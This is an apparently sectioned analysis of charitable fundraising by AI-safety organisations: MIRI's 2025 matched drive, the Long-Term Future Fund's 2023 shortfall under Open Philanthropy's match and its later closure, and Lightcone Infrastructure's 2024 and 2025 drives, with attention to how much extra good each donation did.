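SFF listed $1,392,000 of the award as a matching pledge and the other $215,000 as a "speculation grant", which SFF makes before a funding round is finished. Donors probably had to match the speculation grant too, since SFF attached matching conditions to about $880,000 of that round's speculation grants and MIRI told donors it would receive the grant only if they matched it. If the speculation grant had no conditions, donors were unlocking only $1.39 million.

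A part-time SFF worker explained during the drive that any unclaimed matching money would go back to Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn does not have to spend a fixed sum in each round, so that money would not automatically have gone to another applicant. The match was therefore counterfactual, and a donor who preferred MIRI to whatever Tallinn might fund later had a reason to help claim it.

But MIRI had chosen this risk. Applicants to SFF can ask for an ordinary grant instead, and the SFF worker guessed that MIRI would then have received "less, but not a lot less". If so, MIRI gave up a fairly safe grant of somewhat under $1.6 million for a slightly larger one that it could lose but could also use to persuade donors. The donors' gifts unlocked real money, but only because MIRI had put that money at risk, as Srinivasan did in a much more extreme way when he promised to spend his unclaimed match on partying.

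SFF prefers matches because it wants recipients to have more sources of money and depend less on SFF, and because it wants other donors' views to affect its own grants. The SFF worker also thought that a poor response to the drive would have made SFF less enthusiastic about MIRI in later rounds. If so, a gift in December 2025 could have helped MIRI beyond the match by showing that other people supported it.

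MIRI had also set its own deadline of 31 December 2025. Only four of the 29 charities with matching pledges in the main list chose that date, and most of the others had until March, June or September 2026. MIRI had the largest pledge on the list. The date suited American donors, but it left MIRI no time to make up for slow donations in December.

Naik's point that small donors benefit from a matcher's vetting applies only partly here. SFF's 2025 round had twelve evaluators in three tracks. The six in the Main Track recommended $46,000 for MIRI. The three in the Freedom Track, including the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, recommended $1,561,000, and the Fairness Track recommended nothing. SFF designed its process to fund things that at least one evaluator is excited about, so a large award doesn't require broad support among the evaluators. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were among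 the Main Track evaluators, but nearly all of MIRI's award came from the Freedom Track, so their role can't explain much of it, at least directly.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also lists what SFF's evaluators would have recommended with a bigger budget. MIRI would probably have received $30,000 of an extra $5 million and $160,000 of an extra $15 million (the list gives the charity that receives the money, which is not always the project). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, would have received $1.21 million of the $15 million. So the evaluators seem to have thought that the award nearly covered MIRI's most valuable needs. A donor who relied on SFF's judgment had a good reason to help MIRI claim the match, but much less reason to give to the $2.8 million of the target beyond it.

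### The late rush

Partway through December, most of the match looked likely to go unclaimed. The progress bar showed $547,024, but only about $273,000 of that came from donors. One reader extrapolated from the pace of giving and expected about $368,000 in donations by the deadline, which would have meant MIRI missing out on more than $1.2 million of SFF's money. The reader called this "borderline catastrophic", gave about $1,000, posted about the drive on Twitter, and wondered why MIRI wasn't promoting it harder. Another reader guessed that MIRI might have larger funders ready to step in, but admitted this was pure speculation.

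Donors gave almost five times what the reader had projected. According to MIRI, 71% of the final $1,802,437 came on or after 25 December, and 32% on 31 December alone. The tax year and the match both ended that night. Such rushes can happen even when no tax deadline is near, as in the last week of MIRI's 2016 drive, which closed in October. Some of the 2025 rush may also have come from people who had seen the warnings, but there is no way to separate these causes.

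The drive had about 350 donors, about as many as in 2017 and 2018. MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the money, and 195 new ones. The average returning donor gave about $7,200 and the average new donor about $3,500. About 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more. The donors MIRI thanked by name include Edwin Evans and Richard Schwall, presumably the same two who helped fund its matches in 2014.

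MIRI had wondered whether its old donors would support its move into public advocacy, and this is the best evidence available. Some clearly did, and they gave more on average than the new donors. But even if all 155 returning donors had given in 2018, they would be fewer than half of that year's donors. Over six years, people stop giving for many reasons unrelated to strategy, such as losing a job, losing interest or missing the email. The 195 new donors more than replaced those who didn't return, which suggests that the new work attracted its own supporters.

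MIRI called the drive the largest in its history, which is true if one counts the matching money that made up almost half of the total. Without it, donors gave $1.8 million in 2025, compared with about $2.2 million in December 2017. But about two thirds of the 2017 total came in cryptocurrency at a time of record prices, while cryptocurrency prices were falling in late 2025, which MIRI thought might have reduced its donations. Donors gave about $850,000 in ordinary currency in the 2017 drive, so support roughly doubled if the gifts that depended on the cryptocurrency boom are excluded.

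### A request for outputs and costs

On the EA Forum, a discussion site where MIRI also posted the appeal, one reader asked for a concrete list of what MIRI had produced over the past several years and what it had cost. The reader suspected that MIRI kept most of its work secret because publishing it might help people build dangerous AI. The reader thought this policy might be sensible when asking a few rich donors for money, but was a poor one for raising large sums from the public. The reader suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still say how many hours they took and whether they were still running.

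A MIRI staff member replied in a personal capacity. They confirmed that MIRI had adopted a policy of keeping research private by default, but said it published no full list for a different reason. MIRI wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. The staff member wrote that some donors are happy to fund this and accept that much of it will fail. They said donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give less of their money to MIRI, and that most of the forum's readers were probably such donors.

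The reader wasn't satisfied, and replied that other organisations in the EA community also change direction and run unusual projects, but still have to tell funders which projects worked, how they know, and what the failures show about the staff. The staff member considered the Agent Foundations research and the book clear successes, and the research push of 2020 and 2021 a justified failure. They thought MIRI was good at estimating a project's chances in advance, but couldn't give outsiders much help in judging future projects, because MIRI meant to try things it had never tried before. They said MIRI usually decided whether something was worth doing and then looked for the money, instead of dividing up a fixed budget.

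The answer was honest but didn't give the reader what they had asked for. A donor could find out how MIRI would split $8 million between outreach, operations and research, but not what the book campaign had cost or what an extra $100,000 would achieve. In 2015 MIRI had published five targets with a plan for each, whereas its 2025 case for the $10 million stretch target was that it could hire and start new projects more quickly. The missing detail matters more for gifts beyond the match, because they bring no extra money from SFF to offset a donor's doubts about the work.

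Another critic questioned the warning itself, arguing that MIRI had formed its views before deep learning became the main way of building AI and had never properly explained why such a large change had not altered its conclusions. The staff member answered that the method had never been central to the argument, because it would be very hard to give the right goals to any system capable enough to do what people want from superintelligence. The staff member added that deep learning makes this harder because developers train systems without understanding in detail how they work. The critic replied that a claim of near-certain extinction has to rest on specific assumptions about the technology.

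Much of the money from this drive would go towards spreading that claim, so this disagreement matters more to a donor than the missing list of costs. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but possible might still want governments to know how to stop AI development, and could reasonably fund the governance team while disliking the book. But gifts to the drive supported MIRI as a whole.

### The gifts of early 2026

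The drive had fallen $2.6 million short on the final count, and MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 looking for money. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the target. At that point MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million in donations, so with matching funds it was about $2.8 million short.

If this donor simply wanted to fill the gap, larger December gifts from others would have shrunk the gap and perhaps the January gift. Kaufman had described this kind of displacement, although here nobody had announced a plan to cover the shortfall, and the donor may not have had one in December. In any case, the donors who helped claim the match don't have much to regret, because without them MIRI would have had to ask for SFF's share as well.

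Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million, more than five times the 350 donors' combined total. MIRI said that all these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. It had expected to hold $10 million at the end of 2025, and the gifts would bring that to about $26 million, somewhat less than triple. That would cover more than three years of spending at $8 million a year, and MIRI could now hire with much more confidence.

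MIRI also had little reason to run another drive soon. After spending $8 million to $10 million in 2026, it would still have $16 million to $18 million, which meets its two-year rule unless its 2027 budget is well above $8 million. As of 4 December 2026, it did not appear to have opened a new drive.

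## The Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 shortfall and Open Philanthropy's match

Two years before MIRI's drive, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) ran an appeal with a match about twice as large. MIRI was raising money for its own work, but the LTFF was raising money to grant to others, so its donors were trusting a small group of people to pick projects for them.

### A fund run in spare hours

The LTFF opened in 2017 as one of four funds under EA Funds, an organisation that pools donations and makes grants. It funded work on global catastrophic risks, mainly from AI and pandemics, and specialised in supporting people and projects too small or too new for a large foundation. Its grants included $200,000 for a new AI safety research group at Cambridge, $316,000 for SERI MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, and $23,544 for twelve episodes of a podcast.

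Anyone could apply to the fund at any time. One fund manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5, where zero meant roughly that the grant would do no net good. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold.

The managers did this alongside other jobs, usually for three to ten hours a week. They included Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, and Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, was its only full-time employee. Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. She thought the fund had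 gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

### Why the fund and Open Philanthropy separated

Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's money in 2022 and 84% of that of its sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF). It also paid all of EA Funds' running costs. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy in April 2021, two months after becoming the LTFF's chair, and the EAIF's chair, Max Daniel, joined in November 2022. At Open Philanthropy, both reported to Claire Zabel, who also sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised Parikh.

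Early in 2023, Open Philanthropy's staff proposed a separation from EA Funds, and *EA Funds organisational update* (EA Funds, 2023) announced it that August. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund had made both organisations keener on a grantmaker visibly independent of Open Philanthropy. Small projects would then depend less on one funder, and people might feel freer to disagree with that funder. Open Philanthropy also wanted to protect itself and EA Funds from each other's mistakes.

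Both chairs would step down, and Parikh would report to a different board member. The split was incomplete because the plan still allowed Open Philanthropy staff to serve as ordinary fund managers. EA Funds expected that, because of the split, it would spend much more time fundraising, reject promising applications and have trouble replacing the chairs.

### What the match offered donors

Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a six-month match, under which it would give $2 for every $1 that others gave to either fund, up to $3.5 million per fund. It would not match donors who gave the two funds more than $5 million a year, or who seemed to give over $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel feared that matching such donors would make the funds more dependent on their existing big donors.

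Under the old arrangement, a small donor's gift could displace Open Philanthropy's money, whereas under the match it brought in more.

But Zabel wrote that Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably have spent the money on other grants in the same "longtermist" portfolio, which funds work to improve the long-run future, such as reducing risks from AI and pandemics. The match gave the LTFF money it would not otherwise have received, but probably at the expense of other projects that many LTFF donors also cared about.

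When a donor on Manifund called the threefold boost too good a deal to miss, Zhang said he was reasonably confident that Open Philanthropy would keep the money if the public didn't give. But he warned that the altruistic value of the match could be much less than three times the gift.

Suppose Open Philanthropy's next longtermist dollar does *v* times as much good as a dollar at the LTFF. While the match is open, a $1 gift adds $3 to the LTFF and takes $2 from Open Philanthropy's other grants, so it does as much good as 3 − 2*v* dollars given to the LTFF without a match. That is $1 if *v* is 1, $2 if *v* is 0.5, and nothing if *v* is 1.5.

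People who thought the LTFF chose grants better than Open Philanthropy did therefore had the strongest reason to donate under the match. Zabel intended this. She described the match as a way to amplify the judgment of outsiders who had looked at the funds and liked them, and cautioned against reading it as a strong endorsement.

### The gap and the cap

In the August announcement, Parikh estimated that the LTFF could usefully spend $1 million a month. Based on recent months, he expected donors to give about $120,000 a month, which the match would turn into $360,000. That left a gap of $640,000 a month, or $3.84 million over six months. Since each donated dollar would become $3 with the match, he calculated that another $1.27 million from donors would close the gap.

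Parikh's calculation left out the $3.5 million cap on Open Philanthropy's match. Donors would reach the cap after giving $1.75 million, which would bring the fund to $5.25 million of the $6 million it wanted. Donors alone would have to give the last $750,000, for a total of $2.5 million. That total was $1.78 million more than Parikh expected them to give, a gap about $500,000 larger than the one he calculated. The same method worked for the EAIF because its gap was small enough that its donors would not have reached the cap.

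Parikh and Zhang (2023) corrected this at the end of August in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. They added $200,000 for the LTFF's share of running costs, which made the target $6.2 million.

| Over six months | August announcement | Appeal at the end of August |
|---|---|---|
| Amount the LTFF wanted to spend | $6 million | $6.2 million |
| Donations expected anyway | $720,000 | $700,000 |
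| Match on those donations | $1.44 million | $1.4 million |
| Remaining gap | $3.84 million | $4.1 million |
| Extra donations requested | $1.27 million | $2 million |
| Extra donations needed, allowing for the cap | $1.78 million | $2 million |

The Long-Term Future Fund was asking donors for $2.7 million. Open Philanthropy's match would triple the first $1.75 million, leaving the last $950,000 unmatched.

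The size of the gap also depended on how good a project had to be to get funded. Bergal had derived the $1 million a month from the scoring threshold that the fund adopted after FTX collapsed. A higher threshold would have made the gap smaller, much as a shorter reserve would have made MIRI's smaller. But the LTFF at least published what it would fund at different thresholds.

### What the next dollar would buy

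Charities usually advertise their best past work, as the LTFF did in its appeal. But a new donation pays for projects the charity would otherwise have left out, which may be much less impressive. Zhang and Parikh (2023) tried to describe those projects in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*

Parikh ranked the past six months' applications by average score and added up their costs from the top, which showed how far down the list each budget would reach. He and Zhang then picked applications at random from each band, and Zhang altered and blended them into fictional ones to protect the applicants. The table gives some of these, and each row lists projects that the fund would probably support at that budget but not at the one in the row above.

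| Budget for six months | Score needed | Examples of added grants |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | – | $55,000 for a computer scientist to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced AI models fail |
| $1 million | above 2.9 | $120,000 for a machine learning researcher to develop a new way of studying how models work inside; $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a recent graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher; $15,000 to translate a blog series on AI into Spanish |
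| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $58,000 for a communications firm to train staff at longtermist organisations; $85,000 for a researcher whose previous grant had produced little |
| $10 million | lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think particularly useful |

The threshold had been 2.0 before November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023, and had since risen to 2.9. Donations from the appeal would mostly pay for projects in the $5 million row. Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wanted to do independent research and showed above-average but unexceptional ability. The managers often didn't find the proposal itself very convincing. The median application of this kind scored slightly below 2.5, so the fund would reject many of them even if the drive succeeded.

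The fund generally didn't save money from one year to the next. It raised the threshold when donations fell and lowered it when they rose, so a donor could expect their money to go to roughly the kinds of projects in the table.

Zhang and Parikh admitted that the scores were imprecise far from the threshold, because managers had no reason to distinguish carefully between two obviously good projects. The examples also included little information about the applicants, whose quality mattered a great deal. A reader also pointed out that choosing grants at random gives a $2,000 grant the same chance of selection as a $169,000 one, although the larger grant uses far more of a donor's money. With only a few examples in each row, the list might make the fund's spending look smaller than it was.

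The list still gave donors much more to evaluate than most appeals do. One reader, who had considered giving elsewhere for lack of information, now expected to keep donating to the LTFF. Another, a software developer, began to doubt that his own work deserved a grant and considered earning money to donate instead.

Fund manager Lawrence Chan had reviewed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them. Habryka, another manager, thought the next $1.3 million was among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. That was less than a third of the target, and donors would supply about $430,000 of it. Many SERI MATS participants had applied for money to continue their research and could not wait long. But Habryka was unsure how valuable funding beyond about $2 million would be, had reservations about the fund's future, and had avoided raising money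 for it publicly.

### Slow replies, costs and past grants

The most damaging complaint came from applicants, about slow or missing replies. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the median wait for a decision was 29 days, but the average was 54 because a few people waited far longer. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one applicant wrote that they had applied in late April, emailed twice over the next four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised for missing the emails. It had also put roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of the grants above its threshold on hold until it knew how much money it would have, and at least one applicant hadn't heard about this.

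Bergal blamed much of the delay on the fund's structure. Part-time managers with other jobs and no boss at the fund were hard to hold to deadlines, and accepting applications all year made this worse. She also took a fair share of the blame herself. Hiring was difficult because good researchers usually preferred research, and she wasn't convinced that they should give it up.

In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Zhang 2023), a reader criticized the fund's slow replies to applicants. Its website promised a reply within eight weeks, but that was about the average wait, so many applicants were waiting longer. The reader agreed that the LTFF should get some money for the time being, but thought that if it couldn't manage the basics, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere. Zhang called this "very fair" and added that the funding shortage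 was itself causing delays, because the fund was holding good applications until money arrived and he was putting fundraising ahead of replies.

More money would speed up the decisions that were waiting for it, but it would not give the fund managers more time. The appeal included plans to double the number of fund managers and hire more staff if the fund could find suitable people.

Another reader compared running costs of about $700,000 a year with the roughly $2.4 million a year that the two funds expected from the public, which would make overheads nearly 30%. Parikh replied that the $700,000 covered all four funds and mostly went on assessing applications, including many that the funds paid for with Open Philanthropy's money. The LTFF and EAIF had given away about $10 million each the previous year, so he put overheads below 4%. This answers the comparison, but the percentage could rise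 if the two funds gave away much less. The appeal proposed that public donors pay these costs for the first time, which would leave 94% to 97% of each donation for grantees.

The fund's track record was harder to assess. Parikh and Zhang guessed that their grants had looked about as good as Open Philanthropy's in AI safety and community-building when they made them. They were only then arranging for outsiders to evaluate the results of past grants. On Manifund, a donor called the fund's $200,000 grant to Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, one of its worst, because private investors could have paid. A co-founder replied that the company had received only $22,000 in grants and no investment at the time.

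One EA donor, commenting on the August announcement, had long seen the two funds as a "slush fund" for friends of Open Philanthropy, but later conceded that this view might be out of date or unfair to the LTFF. A former fund manager described a milder version of the problem, in which managers with little time relied on their personal networks, so the fund was much more likely to support people they already knew. The former manager thought full-time staff would help.

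The best outside assessment of the LTFF, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), recommended it as a top-rated fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate effectively, also allocated half the budget of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks to the LTFF. The group found good applicants and a sound basic process, but criticised the LTFF's slow replies and thin written reasoning. It spent only about ten researcher-days on each evaluation, and found no clear reason to prefer the LTFF to Longview's similar fund.

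Readers also asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund these excellent projects directly. A fund manager answered that Open Philanthropy lacked the staff. The LTFF made about 250 small grants a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time workers, and Open Philanthropy was already slow to answer its own grantees. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally, guessed that only about 10% of the LTFF's stronger applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy. It had no open applications for AI safety research, and only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants. These answers make it more plausible that the next project in the LTFF's queue would go unfunded if donors didn't give.

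### How the money came in

Donations arrived quickly at first. By 13 September, two weeks after the appeal went out, the LTFF had about $1.1 million in hand or firmly promised, more than Parikh had expected for the whole six months. With the match it had $3.3 million, enough to spend about $550,000 a month. Zhang wrote that the two funds were no longer "very funding constrained" for the period, though both could put more money to good use.

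Giving then slowed. Donations totalled about $1.28 million in late November and rose by nearly $500,000 over the following month. On 21 December 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund declared its match full. Its dashboard showed only $3.34 million of Open Philanthropy's $3.5 million, but a few donations had yet to appear. Donors had given about $1.75 million, two and a half times the amount expected, and the fund had received about $5.25 million towards its $6.2 million target. The remaining $950,000 would have to come from unmatched gifts.

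The EAIF had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million, and EA Funds did not expect it to claim the rest by the end-of-January deadline. EA Funds told donors that the EAIF was now the better choice if they rated the two funds about equally and both above Open Philanthropy's next grant.

The LTFF's match filled more than a month early, so a small gift in September probably brought in no extra money from Open Philanthropy. It did bring the matching money forward by up to three months, which mattered if Habryka was right that the best projects couldn't wait. The EAIF's match was unlikely to fill, so each dollar given to that fund probably brought in two dollars it would not otherwise have received.

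### The AI Risk Mitigation Fund

Six days after the LTFF's match filled, its managers opened a second fund that would deal only with catastrophic risks from AI, through technical research, policy and training. AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023) announced the "soft launch" on 27 December. Parikh later said the fund was for people outside EA, for example in the tech industry, who wanted to reduce these risks but couldn't spend time choosing projects.

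The AI Risk Mitigation Fund had roughly the same staff as the LTFF, and at first its website mostly listed grants its team had made through the LTFF. It told donors that it expected some of the same applicants, so their gifts would probably free LTFF money for other projects. A donor who wanted to support only AI work could therefore end up indirectly funding something else. In late 2024 Parikh said the new fund had done a few things reasonably well, including finding and funding information security projects, but didn't yet have an approach it could expand.

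### Later appeals and the fund's closure

The LTFF continued to ask for donations after the match ended. The fund's *The grant decision boundary* gave donors another set of fictionalised grants that had narrowly passed or failed. In late 2024, *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* argued that the field needed someone to support early-stage researchers outside the AI companies, career changes and unusual projects. The fund said this would take well over $1 million a year, since $1 million paid for about ten people at $100,000 each. Although this figure was meant as a minimum, the fund was publicly arguing for much less than the $1 million a month it had wanted in 2023.

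The fund's argument for independence had become more specific because Good Ventures had withdrawn from some kinds of work. Someone from the fund guessed that it would consider grants that Open Philanthropy could no longer make with Good Ventures' money, such as grants for campaigns to pause AI, research on whether digital minds could have experiences, or a right-leaning AI think tank. Gifts for such projects would not displace the largest funder's money, but donors couldn't restrict their gifts to this work, and the fund doubted that earmarking would change much if it could move its other money around.

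The managers closed the fund on 11 August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (EA Funds, 2026) gives Parikh's reasons. Many other funders were now making small AI safety grants, and the managers had found other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants he liked best, including those to individuals and companies and those for work close to politics, also created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that by then housed EA Funds.

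The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when it closed. In 2023 it had been short of both money and managers' time, but by the end the lack of time seems to have been the bigger problem. Parikh allotted about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects. Much of this would go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform run by Habryka's organisation, where several funders choose grants together using SFF's S-Process. Lightcone waived its fees, but a commenter noted that the larger conflict of interest was over who would receive the money, since in such a small field the managers would often know the applicants.

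The other $900,000 or so went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The managers retired the old name because they thought that donors had trusted particular people and that a new team should earn its own reputation. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) introduced himself as the new fund's full-time head, with Parikh as an adviser. The fund is asking the public for much more than its seed grant of about $1 million.

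Lowe Lundin's case for donating is nearly the reverse of the one in 2023. He expects wealth from AI companies to bring far more money into the field, but thinks too few organisations are ready to use it and that small grants now would help create more. He promises fast and reliable replies but says he won't publish a target time until the fund can meet it. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund, and Lundin has asked donors to judge it by its quarterly reports, the first of which he promised before the end of 2026.

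## Lightcone Infrastructure's drives of 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Oliver Habryka asked the public for $3 million for his nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, a year after he had avoided raising money publicly for the LTFF. Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum known for its discussion of AI risk, and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, California. When Lightcone appealed for donations again in the winter of 2025, it had less than a month of funding left, compared with fifteen months for MIRI.

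### A forum, a venue and a mortgage

Lightcone develops and moderates LessWrong, which is free to use and carries no advertising. It also runs the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical research. Its staff build websites for other groups too. In 2025 they made the site for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures team's detailed story about how AI might develop over the next few years, and the online material for Soares and Yudkowsky's book. This work pays badly. The AI Futures team gave Lightcone about $100,000, less than Lightcone spent on salaries for the *AI 2027* site.

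Lighthaven is a campus of about 30,000 square feet, which Lightcone rents out for conferences and research programmes. It cost $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and brought in $3.2 million. Lightcone used $3.1 million in donations to cover the other $400,000, about $1.7 million for LessWrong and its remaining projects, and $1 million in mortgage interest deferred from an earlier year.

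Someone who donated to support the forum was also helping to pay for a building, Lighthaven. In a normal year, Lighthaven would need about a fifth of Lightcone's donations, but in 2025 it took 45% because of the late interest payment.

The venue, Lighthaven, could come closer to paying for itself. About $300,000 of its costs were property tax, and Lightcone had applied for an exemption that would bring a refund. But the venue's largest client, the mentoring programme MATS, was leaving. MATS had booked Lighthaven for five months of 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the venue's revenue. Habryka thought Lighthaven would eventually earn more without MATS, which paid less per day than almost any other client, but he expected revenue to rise by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026.

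### How the large funders fell away

FTX had been one of Lightcone's funders. After the exchange collapsed, Lightcone postponed a mortgage payment while it dealt with the disruption, and the FTX estate, which was recovering money for the bankrupt company's creditors, sued it. Lightcone had also run a small grant programme, Lightspeed Grants. When a reader asked on the EA Forum, in *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Lightcone replied that the work didn't pay well and that giving away millions of dollars had not combined well with being sued by FTX. The lawsuit ended in a settlement.

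Open Philanthropy started to withdraw its funding from Lightcone in 2023, though it was still willing to pay for LessWrong. It gave Lightcone $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects and $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work.

In 2024 Good Ventures, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money, decided to stop funding several areas, including the kind of work Lightcone does. Lightcone, which lost funding as a result, attributes the decision to its funders' political and reputational concerns, and believes that Open Philanthropy has "some kind of blacklist" that prevents it from recommending grants to Lightcone. Eli Rose, who had evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, said only that Good Ventures had left "this broad space" before Open Philanthropy decided whether to renew its support. If Lightcone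 is right about the reason, the decision is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

Lightcone told donors that every institution that had funded it still considered it highly cost-effective. Rose was more cautious. He thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety but was "not sure where we would have landed" on further funding. Good Ventures' decision ruled out a grant that was already uncertain.

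Few other institutions could replace the money. The grant programmes that governments and AI companies were setting up paid for research but not for the forums and venues that researchers use. The EAIF gave Lightcone a grant in 2025, but Habryka did not expect another. The fund was moving into the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he thought its new leaders would worry more about being associated with Lightcone.

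### Why SFF pays less than its evaluators suggest

That left SFF, whose evaluators have continued to recommend grants to Lightcone. Two things reduce what it receives.

SFF bars evaluators from recommending money to organisations run by their friends, and Lightcone's staff know many of the people SFF recruits. Historically, about half of the evaluators have been excluded from decisions about Lightcone, so they couldn't direct any of their share of the budget to it. If half are excluded, and they would have been about as generous as the others, Lightcone gets roughly half as much as it otherwise would. The rule is reasonable because it stops friends from funding one another, but it has the greatest effect on an organisation whose job is to bring this community together.

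The other reduction comes from the FTX settlement. Jaan Tallinn and SFC, a company linked to SFF, put $1.7 million towards it, which Tallinn treated as an advance on later donations. He expects to pay only half of any future grant that SFF's evaluators recommend for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million. The evaluators would have to recommend $2.58 million in total before Lightcone could receive its grants in full again.

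SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, and Lightcone applied for a match of 25 cents per dollar donated to that year's drive. Half was held back, which left a match of 12.5 cents. SFF would match up to $2.6 million in donations at this rate, so Lightcone could receive at most $325,000.

A $1,000 gift to Lightcone therefore brought in $125 from SFF, while the same gift to MIRI could bring in $1,000. The Lightcone gift also reduced the amount Tallinn was holding back by another $125. Lightcone would benefit from that reduction only if SFF recommended further grants, but Lightcone expected to be very close to receiving full payments again if it met its target. Even with both sums counted in full, the gift was worth $1,250, so the match added little to the case for giving.

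### The 2024 drive

Lightcone asked for $3 million at the end of 2024, mainly because it had two years of mortgage interest to pay in addition to its usual costs. The drive raised just over $2 million. Some of this came as shares in private companies, which Lightcone couldn't spend until it sold them.

Lightcone's backup plan was to borrow against a property worth about $1 million next to Lighthaven. The loan would have been expensive, because commercial lenders dislike lending to nonprofits. In mid-2025, money from SFF and the EAIF allowed Lightcone to make the late payment without a loan.

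The missing third of the target therefore came after the drive, largely from institutions rather than the public. Large funders also filled the gap after MIRI's 2025 drive, but Lightcone had less reason to expect such help again, because the EAIF's grant was probably its last to Lightcone and Tallinn was holding back half of SFF's grant.

### The 2025 drive

With no late interest to pay, Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and aimed for $3 million. It told donors what different totals would mean:

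- **Below $1.4 million:** Lightcone would close unless it had firm promises of more money. It would begin selling Lighthaven and find somewhere to keep LessWrong's content.
- **$1.4 million:** it would survive by taking out a mortgage on the neighbouring property. This would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and probably another $30,000 to $50,000 in lost venue income.
- **$2 million:** it would carry on as before, with at least one more major project and one or two new staff.
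- **$3 million:** it would have some reserves and money for new work, such as AI writing tools on LessWrong, videos about AI risk and better ways for donors to coordinate their grants.

Given these figures, the effect of a $1,000 donation depends unusually heavily on how much everyone else gives. If the drive would otherwise end just short of $1.4 million, the donation might help save the organisation. Between $1.4 million and $2 million, it would mostly spare Lightcone from an expensive loan and the limits that came with it. Above $2 million, it would pay for expansion.

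Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), the donation page for the drive, showed a total of $1,457,155 in June 2026, against a goal of $2 million. This is probably not exactly what the drive raised. The figure may leave out some large gifts, because Lightcone invited people giving large amounts of cryptocurrency or unusual assets to send them directly, and British donors had to use other charities to get tax relief. It may also include gifts made after the drive ended, because the page was still accepting donations.

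If donors gave exactly that amount and all of it qualified for the match, SFF would have added about $182,000, for a total of roughly $1.64 million. That would have put Lightcone about $240,000 above the minimum it needed to survive but well short of its ordinary budget. If it also received large gifts elsewhere, it may have reached $2 million. Lightcone was still operating in the summer of 2026, when it launched a new funding platform.

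### The estimates Lightcone gave donors

Lightcone published several estimates of how much good it does per dollar, which it called rough. Its best evidence came from surveys in 2020 and 2023, in which Open Philanthropy asked people already doing promising work on global catastrophic risks which organisations and writers had helped them get there. About 200 people responded in 2020 and 350 in 2023.

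For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy gave more weight to people whose work it expected to have more impact, and compared each organisation's influence with its cost. LessWrong cost $46 for each point of impact. Only SPARC, a programme run mostly by volunteers, cost less, at $9. The career adviser 80,000 Hours cost $88 and the training nonprofit CFAR $273. Open Philanthropy had chosen some of the organisations in the table because their budgets were easy to find, and Lightcone left out one other at that organisation's request.

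Lightcone made its own comparison of organisations using the 2023 survey, dividing the number of times people listed each one among their four most important influences by that organisation's spending from 2020 to early 2023.

| | Mentions | Approximate annual budget | Mentions per $1 million spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | $2.3 million | 6.8 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | $6 million | 6.4 |
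| University groups | 90 | $5 million | about 5 |
| EA conferences | 70 | $6 million | 3.6 |

Lightcone's lead over 80,000 Hours is too small to mean much. Open Philanthropy had rounded the counts to the nearest five, and Lightcone's 55 is the sum of two rounded numbers, so rounding alone could have reversed the order. Lightcone called its case for first place "kind of unstable" and claimed only to be competitive with the best options. But the count may understate LessWrong's influence, because it leaves out 45 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing, much of which readers find on the site.

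The surveys are better evidence about the past than about 2026, because they cover years when there were few places to discuss AI risk seriously. One donor, who gave $10,000 and credited LessWrong with introducing him to the subject, expected the site to matter less in the future because so many other people were discussing advanced AI. He still considered Lightcone one of the best places to give. The surveys also cover very little of Lighthaven's work.

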